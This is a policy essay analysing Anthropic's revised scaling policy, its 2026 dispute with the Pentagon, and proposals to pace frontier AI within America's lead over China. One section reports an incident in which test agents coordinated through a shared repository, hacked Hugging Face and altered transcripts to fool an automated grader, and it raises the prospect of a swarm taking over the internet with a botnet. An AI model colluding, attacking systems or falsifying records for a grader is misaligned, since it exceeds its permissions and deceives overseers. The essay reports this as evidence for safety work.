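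The threshold for a required delay is also high. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic would not have to delay solely because a model made biological weapons easier to build, although it still plans to protect such a model at level 3 or higher.

The appendix is unusually clear on the second test, though. Anthropic says the purpose of a lead is to allow time to make a model safe. This resembles the buffer argument, but it concerns one company's lead over its rivals rather than America's lead over China. Anthropic gave no figure for a "significant" lead.

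### Are the competitors companies or countries?

The rewritten policy presents Anthropic's competitors as companies, referring to "other relevant AI developers" and to what "any other company" does, and names no country as a competitor. It mentions foreign governments as possible thieves of model weights and as regulators who should harmonise their rules. Anthropic did not argue in its announcement of the rewrite that democracies must stay ahead. Axios linked the change to growing pressure among labs and between America and China, but Anthropic's stated reasons include only the pressure among labs.

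On the first test, the case for version 3.0 depends almost entirely on safety and not at all on China. Anthropic's main claim is that pausing unilaterally could make the world less safe, which uses the safety-first rationale to explain why a lab should not have to stop.

The 2026 rewrite loosened Anthropic's rules against theft by foreign states, which suggests that national security did not drive it. Anthropic had told the White House in 2025 that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously weaken export controls, but the rewrite moved the relevant standard from its requirements to its recommendations. The "rogue state" exception was already gone by version 2.2, and Anthropic did not restore it.

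China could still matter in practice. The policy counts a Chinese lab as a competitor if it will "soon" have a highly capable model, but Anthropic did not define "soon". In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. The missing definition hardly matters while American labs are each other's closest rivals. But if they all agreed to slow down, Anthropic would have to decide whether a Chinese lab several months behind was close enough that Anthropic no longer had to wait.

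### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

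In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties, including that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an ambiguous result persuades few people.

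Politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models, which describes its top security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible". This example is relevant only if later safety levels would have required SL5, because the standard that Anthropic recommends for the industry's most capable models is roughly SL4, one level lower.

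Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It could have kept the promise on paper by defining the next levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. It also changed the rule openly, before a pause became necessary. But it therefore gave up the promise because of a situation that, by its own account, "has not yet arisen".

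The argument against pausing alone assumes that a paused lab soon loses its influence. In 2023 Anthropic planned to keep serving customers with its existing models during a pause, which would have given it revenue and something to study, at least for a time. The argument also assumes that nobody would follow the paused lab's example. But Anthropic credits the original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, and with informing laws such as SB 53. Adopting a framework is much easier for a rival than stopping work, so this is only modest evidence that others would have joined a pause.

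### Was the promise ever workable?

Max Tegmark told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had always talked "such a big game about safety". He also blamed the companies for the race itself, saying they had stalled meaningful regulation for years and that competition might not have become so fierce if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. The charge of stalling regulation fits the industry better than it fits Anthropic in 2025, when the company supported SB 53 and opposed a ban on state AI laws.

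Other critics stressed how central the promise had been. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described it as a pledge to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped Anthropic's ability to control them. Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI, whose promise to stop competing with a safer project had already become less prominent.

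A board member defended the more flexible approach as preferable to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The comparison is awkward for the defence because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would want to be released when he heard the Sirens, and a promise to pause is useful for much the same reason.

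*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by somebody involved in developing such policies, offers a better defence. It says that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal", although many people assumed that it was. The hope was that governments with the will to act would treat company policies as a floor for regulation. Without that will, the policies might be the best protection available. On this account, the policy was mainly a way to improve safeguards and prepare for laws, and it achieved some of that.

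But Anthropic had encouraged the other reading. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, said the company was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. The defenders may be right that one company could not have kept such a promise for long. That is a reason to think Anthropic should not have made it, or should have attached conditions from the start, but it doesn't make the withdrawal any smaller.

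### What still binds Anthropic

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. In April, after readers asked about version 3.0, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix did not cover. This may be sincere, but Anthropic was always free to pause, and the statement creates no new duty.

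The changes to oversight are more substantial. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic stopped promising an unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees one to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions.

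Anthropic has also revised the Roadmap. In April it announced that it had met two goals by launching its moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals.

The July revision also narrowed the meaning of "highly capable", on which the duty to delay depends. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of progress. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold. Anthropic specified that dramatic help from AI would not be enough if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. This exclusion is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement,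 but AI could do much of Anthropic's research without reaching it.

Version 3.4 therefore does better on disclosure than on restraint, and restraint counts for more on the third test. Outsiders can see whether a Risk Report appears on time, but they can't easily tell whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and that belief determines how long the delay lasts. Withdrawing the unconditional pause counts as abandoning that commitment, even though Anthropic justified the withdrawal on safety grounds. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, asking for the collective restraint that Anthropic had said it could not provide alone.

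## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy took effect, Dario Amodei met Secretary of War Pete Hegseth. Hegseth wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Amodei had argued since 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority. The dispute shows how much a lab that makes this argument will let a democracy's military do with its models.

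### Claude in the armed forces

Anthropic had been a willing supplier. In 2024 it began providing Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers. The Pentagon has used dedicated models called Claude Gov since March 2025, and that summer its AI office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Al Jazeera, cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), said American forces had reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

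The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out largely uncontested facts. Anthropic wrote looser rules for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. It let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

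These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon was running it. At first, officials showed no sign of objecting to the limits. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while both were in force, after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that later launched with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. One section of the memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism,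 In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

### The two refusals

That month Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he proposed that democracies use AI to defend themselves in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He wanted to draw "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". By then he and Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, had been exchanging draft contract terms for weeks.

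Two days after the meeting with Hegseth, Amodei (2026) publicly explained the refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He began by stressing "the existential importance of using AI" to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He then gave quite different reasons for each limit he was keeping.

He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". Some of it is legal, he wrote, but only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful AI system could combine them into a complete picture of each person's life across the whole population.

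His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mostly practical. He said they might be critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them and that the necessary oversight does not exist yet. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

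The principle in the January essay explains the refusal on surveillance better than the refusal on weapons. If Claude were perfectly reliable, mass surveillance of Americans would be worse, but much of Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would disappear. He would still want rules for overseeing them.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the military planned either use. He said it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he noted is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. He called the story to the contrary "fake", according to Common Dreams.

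If Parnell was right, it is hard to see why either side let the deal fail. The Pentagon would have lost nothing by promising not to do what it had no wish to do, and Anthropic would have lost little by relying on the law. Most likely, Anthropic regards some lawful conduct, such as analysing purchased data in bulk, as mass surveillance, while the Pentagon regards it as ordinary intelligence work. Fortune (2026) also suspected that the dispute was about definitions. An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the Pentagon's last offer came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

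### From ultimatum to label

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon shut it out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

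Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. They are a little less contradictory than he claimed, because a customer that depends on a product faces a real risk if its maker may refuse to supply it. But the way to reduce that risk is to secure the supply or find a second source, and the label would cut the supply off.

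At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and announced the label. He said military contractors could do no business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

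Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that the military would depend on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and had wanted a say in operational decisions.

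The last complaint has some basis. Michael later testified that in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under fire could not reasonably depend on that call. But the call could only have widened what the contract allowed, because without it the limit would have had no exceptions.

The complaint about the operation is weaker. It concerned a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Michael's behaviour also gives reason to doubt the claims of hostility. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

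### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI also says it kept control of its own safeguards. On paper, OpenAI obtained both of the limits that Anthropic had lost its contracts over, as well as the one on automated decisions.

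In an internal memo that The Information published in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and much of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He thought the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He was writing in anger about a competitor, so his account alone is weak evidence.

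Hegseth's January memorandum, which required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, is better evidence. Either the Pentagon made an exception for OpenAI, or OpenAI's limits are compatible with the clause because they forbid only what the law already forbids. In the second case, they don't cover the purchased data that worried Amodei. Google's contract two months later also combined such a clause with stated limits.

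On a more charitable reading, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's way of enforcing them, since it doesn't need to call a supplier that relies on its own filters. Politics may also have mattered, as Amodei claimed. OpenAI says companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

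### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | a 2010 military procurement law | the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference is a "supply chain risk" | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Ruling | Lin struck the label down on 27 August 2026 | two of three judges upheld the label on 25 September 2026 |
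| Finding on motive | retaliation for public criticism | a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Position in late November | a permanent injunction protects Anthropic | the label applies, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment, denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond, and exceeded its powers by telling contractors to cut all ties with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from any company it chose, but wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

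In April the appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the label during the war with Iran, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement. In September the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without being hostile. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms.

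Lin's account makes that evidence look weaker. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority still found it reasonable to worry about how Anthropic had trained the model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the label "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing.

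Each court is partly right about Hegseth's motive. He had tied his threat to a single contract term before he carried it out, which supports the judges in Washington. But a disagreement about that term doesn't explain why he barred contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he wrote about its "ideology" when he did so. Lin's explanation fits those actions better.

The Washington ruling lets the government use the law against an American company simply because its restrictions conflict with what the military wants, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). Anthropic told the court that this leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broad legal question,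 according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon continued to remove Claude. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the department had used the model to support operations in Iran even after talks collapsed, but by September was moving all classified work to other companies' systems. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying on CNBC on 20 November that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

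The rest of the government did not shut Anthropic out. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved public-sector cybersecurity teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud service for government. Participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Officials are unlikely to see Anthropic as a saboteur if they let it examine the code of sensitive systems.

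### Arming the state and limiting it

Critics say that Anthropic's position is inconsistent. If AI will decide the contest with China, as Amodei maintains, then a lab that withholds some of its AI weakens the side it claims to support. They also argue that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Thayer (2026) made the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

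*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the institute later cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. Its reasoning is presumably that a private company should not control a technology as dangerous as Anthropic describes. Amodei invites this argument when he compares AI to nuclear weapons, as he often does, because nobody would let a contractor set conditions on the use of a warhead.

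Amodei has a good answer on surveillance. He wants democracies to lead because of what autocracies would do with AI, and one of his main concerns is that they would surveil their own citizens. A democracy that did the same would give up part of what its lead was supposed to protect. His limit on surveillance therefore comes from the same concern as his wish to arm democracies, and the two are consistent. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials have gone further and argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

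Amodei's case is weaker on weapons. He concedes that democracies may need fully autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about when AI is ready and who should decide that. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, but the Pentagon runs its own tests before it approves each model and knows far more about combat. A general who thought China was about to deploy such weapons might reasonably accept a less reliable system than Amodei would.

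The complaint about democratic authority is also partly right. When Amodei says that the law has not caught up, he is proposing to fill the gap with a contract that no voter approved. Anthropic has also asked Congress to act, and in June Amodei called for a ban on buying Americans' data for mass analysis. But until Congress acts, nobody has voted for AI surveillance either. A company that refuses to sell is not making law, because the customer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Even Thayer accepts that Anthropic could have declined the business. But Anthropic could not expect to keep the contract on terms the Pentagon had rejected, and Amodei acknowledged this when he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

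Michael later described the limits much more broadly than the record supports. On CNBC he said that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which would have made it very hard for the Pentagon to work with the company. But Anthropic had already agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, and Amodei said it had never objected to particular operations.

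A better criticism is that the limits are too narrow for the principle behind them, because they protect only Americans. Amodei supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence", which leaves room for surveillance of entire foreign populations. People in those countries might well associate such surveillance with autocracy.

### A promise that held

On the three tests, this case differs from the others because it concerned how a customer could use AI rather than how fast Anthropic would build it. Amodei always gave national security as his reason for supplying the military. He cited safety as a reason for withholding Claude from autonomous weapons, and pointed out that the two limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of his models. Nothing in the February statement would have slowed Anthropic's own work.

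Amodei added a list of things democracies should not do with their lead, which the 2024 essay and its proposal for a coalition had not included. He did not suggest using any of that lead to gain time for safety research.

One weakness of the commitment was that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. But Anthropic kept this promise even though it lost money by doing so, which cannot be said of most promises in this history. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than the several hundred million dollars Anthropic says it gave up by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The label cost far more. Anthropic puts its losses in the billions, though no court has confirmed the figure. The company could afford it, and in November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing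 ever, but Amodei could not have known that in February.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors would supply whatever it withheld, and they did. Anthropic had just used much the same reasoning to drop its promise to pause, but it did not apply that reasoning to surveillance or weapons. It lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon, but might have fallen behind the frontier if it had paused.

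## Proposals to slow down within the lead over China

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone because its rivals would have carried on. If every American lab slowed down together, they would lose ground only to China. Supporters of the buffer argument say America can accept this because democracies can use the time that a lead over China gives them to make AI safe. Dario Amodei made this argument in January 2026, and by September he was asking the whole industry to act on it.

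### A slight moderation

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argued that AI could not be stopped, or slowed much, because other companies and countries would go ahead regardless. But he thought democracies could deny autocracies the chips and chipmaking equipment they need to build powerful AI, then use the time gained to build it more carefully and still build it first. He saw this as a path to a "slight moderation" of the pace of AI development.

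He had given senators an early version in 2023, when he said protecting the supply chain would leave America room for strict rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case the following year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay Situational Awareness. He wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", and that the greatest danger was a tight race in which democracies and autocracies both abandoned caution.

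In January, Amodei also advised keeping rules as simple and light as possible, because regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires. He thought there was a decent chance that stronger action would eventually be justified, but only if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about export controls but complained in *On the Adolescence of Technology* that he had reaffirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much to slow it. Mowshowitz also doubted that treating China so openly as an adversary would end well. The first complaint is fair. Amodei now wanted to use some of the lead for safety, whereas in 2024 he had mentioned only military superiority and bargaining power, but the "slight" moderation he proposed could mean a month or a year.

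### Two reasons to go slower

By September Amodei believed that the evidence had appeared. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and he gave two reasons.

The first was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he linked to accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the process went unchecked, it could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

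The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents began to communicate through a software repository that their test environments shared. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and altered the transcripts of their work to fool the automated grader. Amodei stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that some of them sacrificed themselves for the group. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

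The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate on harmful acts nobody ordered, and that a leading lab can fail to contain them. It is much weaker evidence for the timetable, because Amodei gave no calculation for the six to twelve months. He had an obvious interest in drawing attention to a competitor's failure, but he also acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and told every lab to act as though this incident had happened to it.

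He objected to the 2023 pause proposal because nobody could say what labs would do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been, he wrote, like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considered current models worth studying. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted labs to use the time for alignment, testing, running their own operations more reliably, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

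He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI. That benefit doesn't depend on how capable the models are, so it would have been just as good a reason to slow down in 2023.

### Evaluators, companies and governments

The first of Amodei's three proposed steps was for each frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.

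Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Under competition law, rivals who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel, so Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver. He thought regulating every American frontier company would work best because it would also bind those that refuse to cooperate, but laws take time, so he wanted companies to start voluntarily.

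Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, describes four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles.

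The evaluators are supposed to make the later promises believable, so it matters who employs them. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. Sinha objects that bank examiners work for the regulator, whereas a lab would invite and contract its own evaluators and could still redact some of what they wrote. The American Conservative adds that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, receives money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. None of this shows that METR's work is biased, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The obvious remedy is for a government agency to appoint and pay the evaluators. Amodei asked labs to work with government to formalise the evaluators' role.

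SALT is a poor model for the speed limit. Satellites can count missiles, but Sinha points out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. He compares the problem to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. That precedent suggests Washington and Beijing would most easily agree on limits that outsiders can observe, such as the number of chips in a training centre. Amodei accepts that labs may find ways around such limits on inputs.

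### What a lead can pay for

According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei accepts that America's lead limits how far democracies can slow down, since slowing by more than that lead would let China overtake them.

A lead of six months means that Chinese labs will reach today's American level in six months. If Chinese labs continue at full speed while American labs slow to a fraction *r* of that speed for *T* months, the American labs use up (1 − *r*)*T* months of their lead. At half speed for a year, they use up six months.

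| Lead over China | Months until it is gone at three-quarter speed | At half speed | At a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 months | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 24 months | 96 | 48 | 24 |

Amodei hoped that slowing down would allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. However much the labs slow down, each month gained this way uses up a month of their lead. If American labs could reach that level in 12 months at normal speed, they would need 24 months at half speed. A Chinese lab six months behind would get there in 18 months, half a year before them. An extra year or two would therefore use up 12 to 24 months of lead, and most estimates put the actual lead at well under a year.

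Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". He was right about commercial advantage, at least among the companies that slow down together, but the United States would sacrifice its lead unless China slowed down too or America first gained a longer lead than it has.

Amodei wanted America to widen its lead over China as well as slow down within it. To widen the lead, he called for tighter chip controls, better protection against theft, and action against distillation. In its May policy paper, Anthropic aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same amount of extra time that Amodei wanted in September. But if America used all of that lead for safety, China would reach the critical level at the same time. To get there six months ahead, America would need to start with a lead of 18 to 30 months.

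Even a partial agreement with China would help. Suppose China slowed to three-quarter speed while American labs went at half speed. America would then lose a quarter of a month of its lead each month instead of half a month, and a six-month lead would last two years. If both sides slowed equally, the lead would not shrink.

America's short lead is still useful. If Amodei is right that a catastrophic swarm could be six to twelve months away, another six months would increase the time available for safety work by 50 to 100 percent. That would help a team trying to find out why agents attack their graders a great deal, though less than a year or two would.

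### A rival that follows

This arithmetic assumes Chinese labs would keep going at full speed whatever American labs did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, where there is less wind. They can train on American models' answers, copy methods American labs have proved, and buy specialised training data for less a few months after the leaders do. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to follow.

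ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. It relies partly on the Institute for Progress, which calculated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. That advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and the institute estimated that distillation cuts this lead in half.

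Nobody has measured how much a Chinese lab would slow if American labs did. If, for illustration, it lost half a month of progress for every month that American labs gave up, a year at half speed would shorten the American lead by three months instead of six. The extra year that Amodei wants would shorten it by six months, which is about the whole lead.

That is probably too generous. A lab that is seven months behind still has seven months of American progress to copy, so it could close much of the gap before a lack of new American models slowed it down. It would miss those models most once it had caught up and had to advance on its own. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore stronger against the fear that China would race far ahead than against the fear that it would catch up.

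It is also in tension with Amodei's plan. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting attempts to extract it have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If such defences hold, Chinese labs will fall further behind, which gives America a longer lead in which to slow down. But those labs will also depend less on American models, so they will slow down less when American labs do.

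The method of slowing down matters too. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute gives American labs a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three months. Labs that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of their lead, and ChinaTalk accordingly expects restrictions on compute to take a chunk out of the lead without eliminating it. But the labs would also gain only about three months of extra time. To gain a full year by this method alone, they would have to give up more than 90 per cent of their compute, leaving them with only slightly more than Chinese labs have.

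In ChinaTalk's other scenario, labs keep building at full speed but wait longer to release new models. If Chinese labs learn mainly from released models, a six-month delay deprives them of about six months of material, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. This gives safety testers more time without shrinking the lead much. It doesn't address Amodei's first concern, though, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

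### Which lead?

Bauschard's question about what it means to lead matters here because the arithmetic above depends on how the lead is measured. Epoch AI's average gap of seven months is based on models' public release dates. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for a while, whereas Chinese labs seem to release theirs quickly.

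Astral Codex Ten argues that China's best chance lies in applications, and that it plans to accept a gap of one or two years in models while it puts its AI into robots, drones and factories. If America's concern is a stronger Chinese army, its safety margin may be smaller than its lead in models suggests.

Bauschard is right that "lead" needs a definition. For a slowdown meant to keep recursive self-improvement under control, the relevant lead is in automating AI research, which is mostly software work. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs seem to have copied most, and come closest to American labs, in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. The lead Amodei would use to slow down may therefore be shorter than seven months, which would make the plan harder to carry out.

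### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Both sides of the argument about pacing can draw on it.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of a disaster that ruins everybody is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team finds losing as bad as a disaster.

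In a race between two teams that know each other's strength, the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and wins, the result is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The rival could instead cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ and win, which is worth almost *s* − Δ, so it will cut corners whenever *es* is greater than Δ. The leader can choose safety of at most Δ/*e* without provoking this, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

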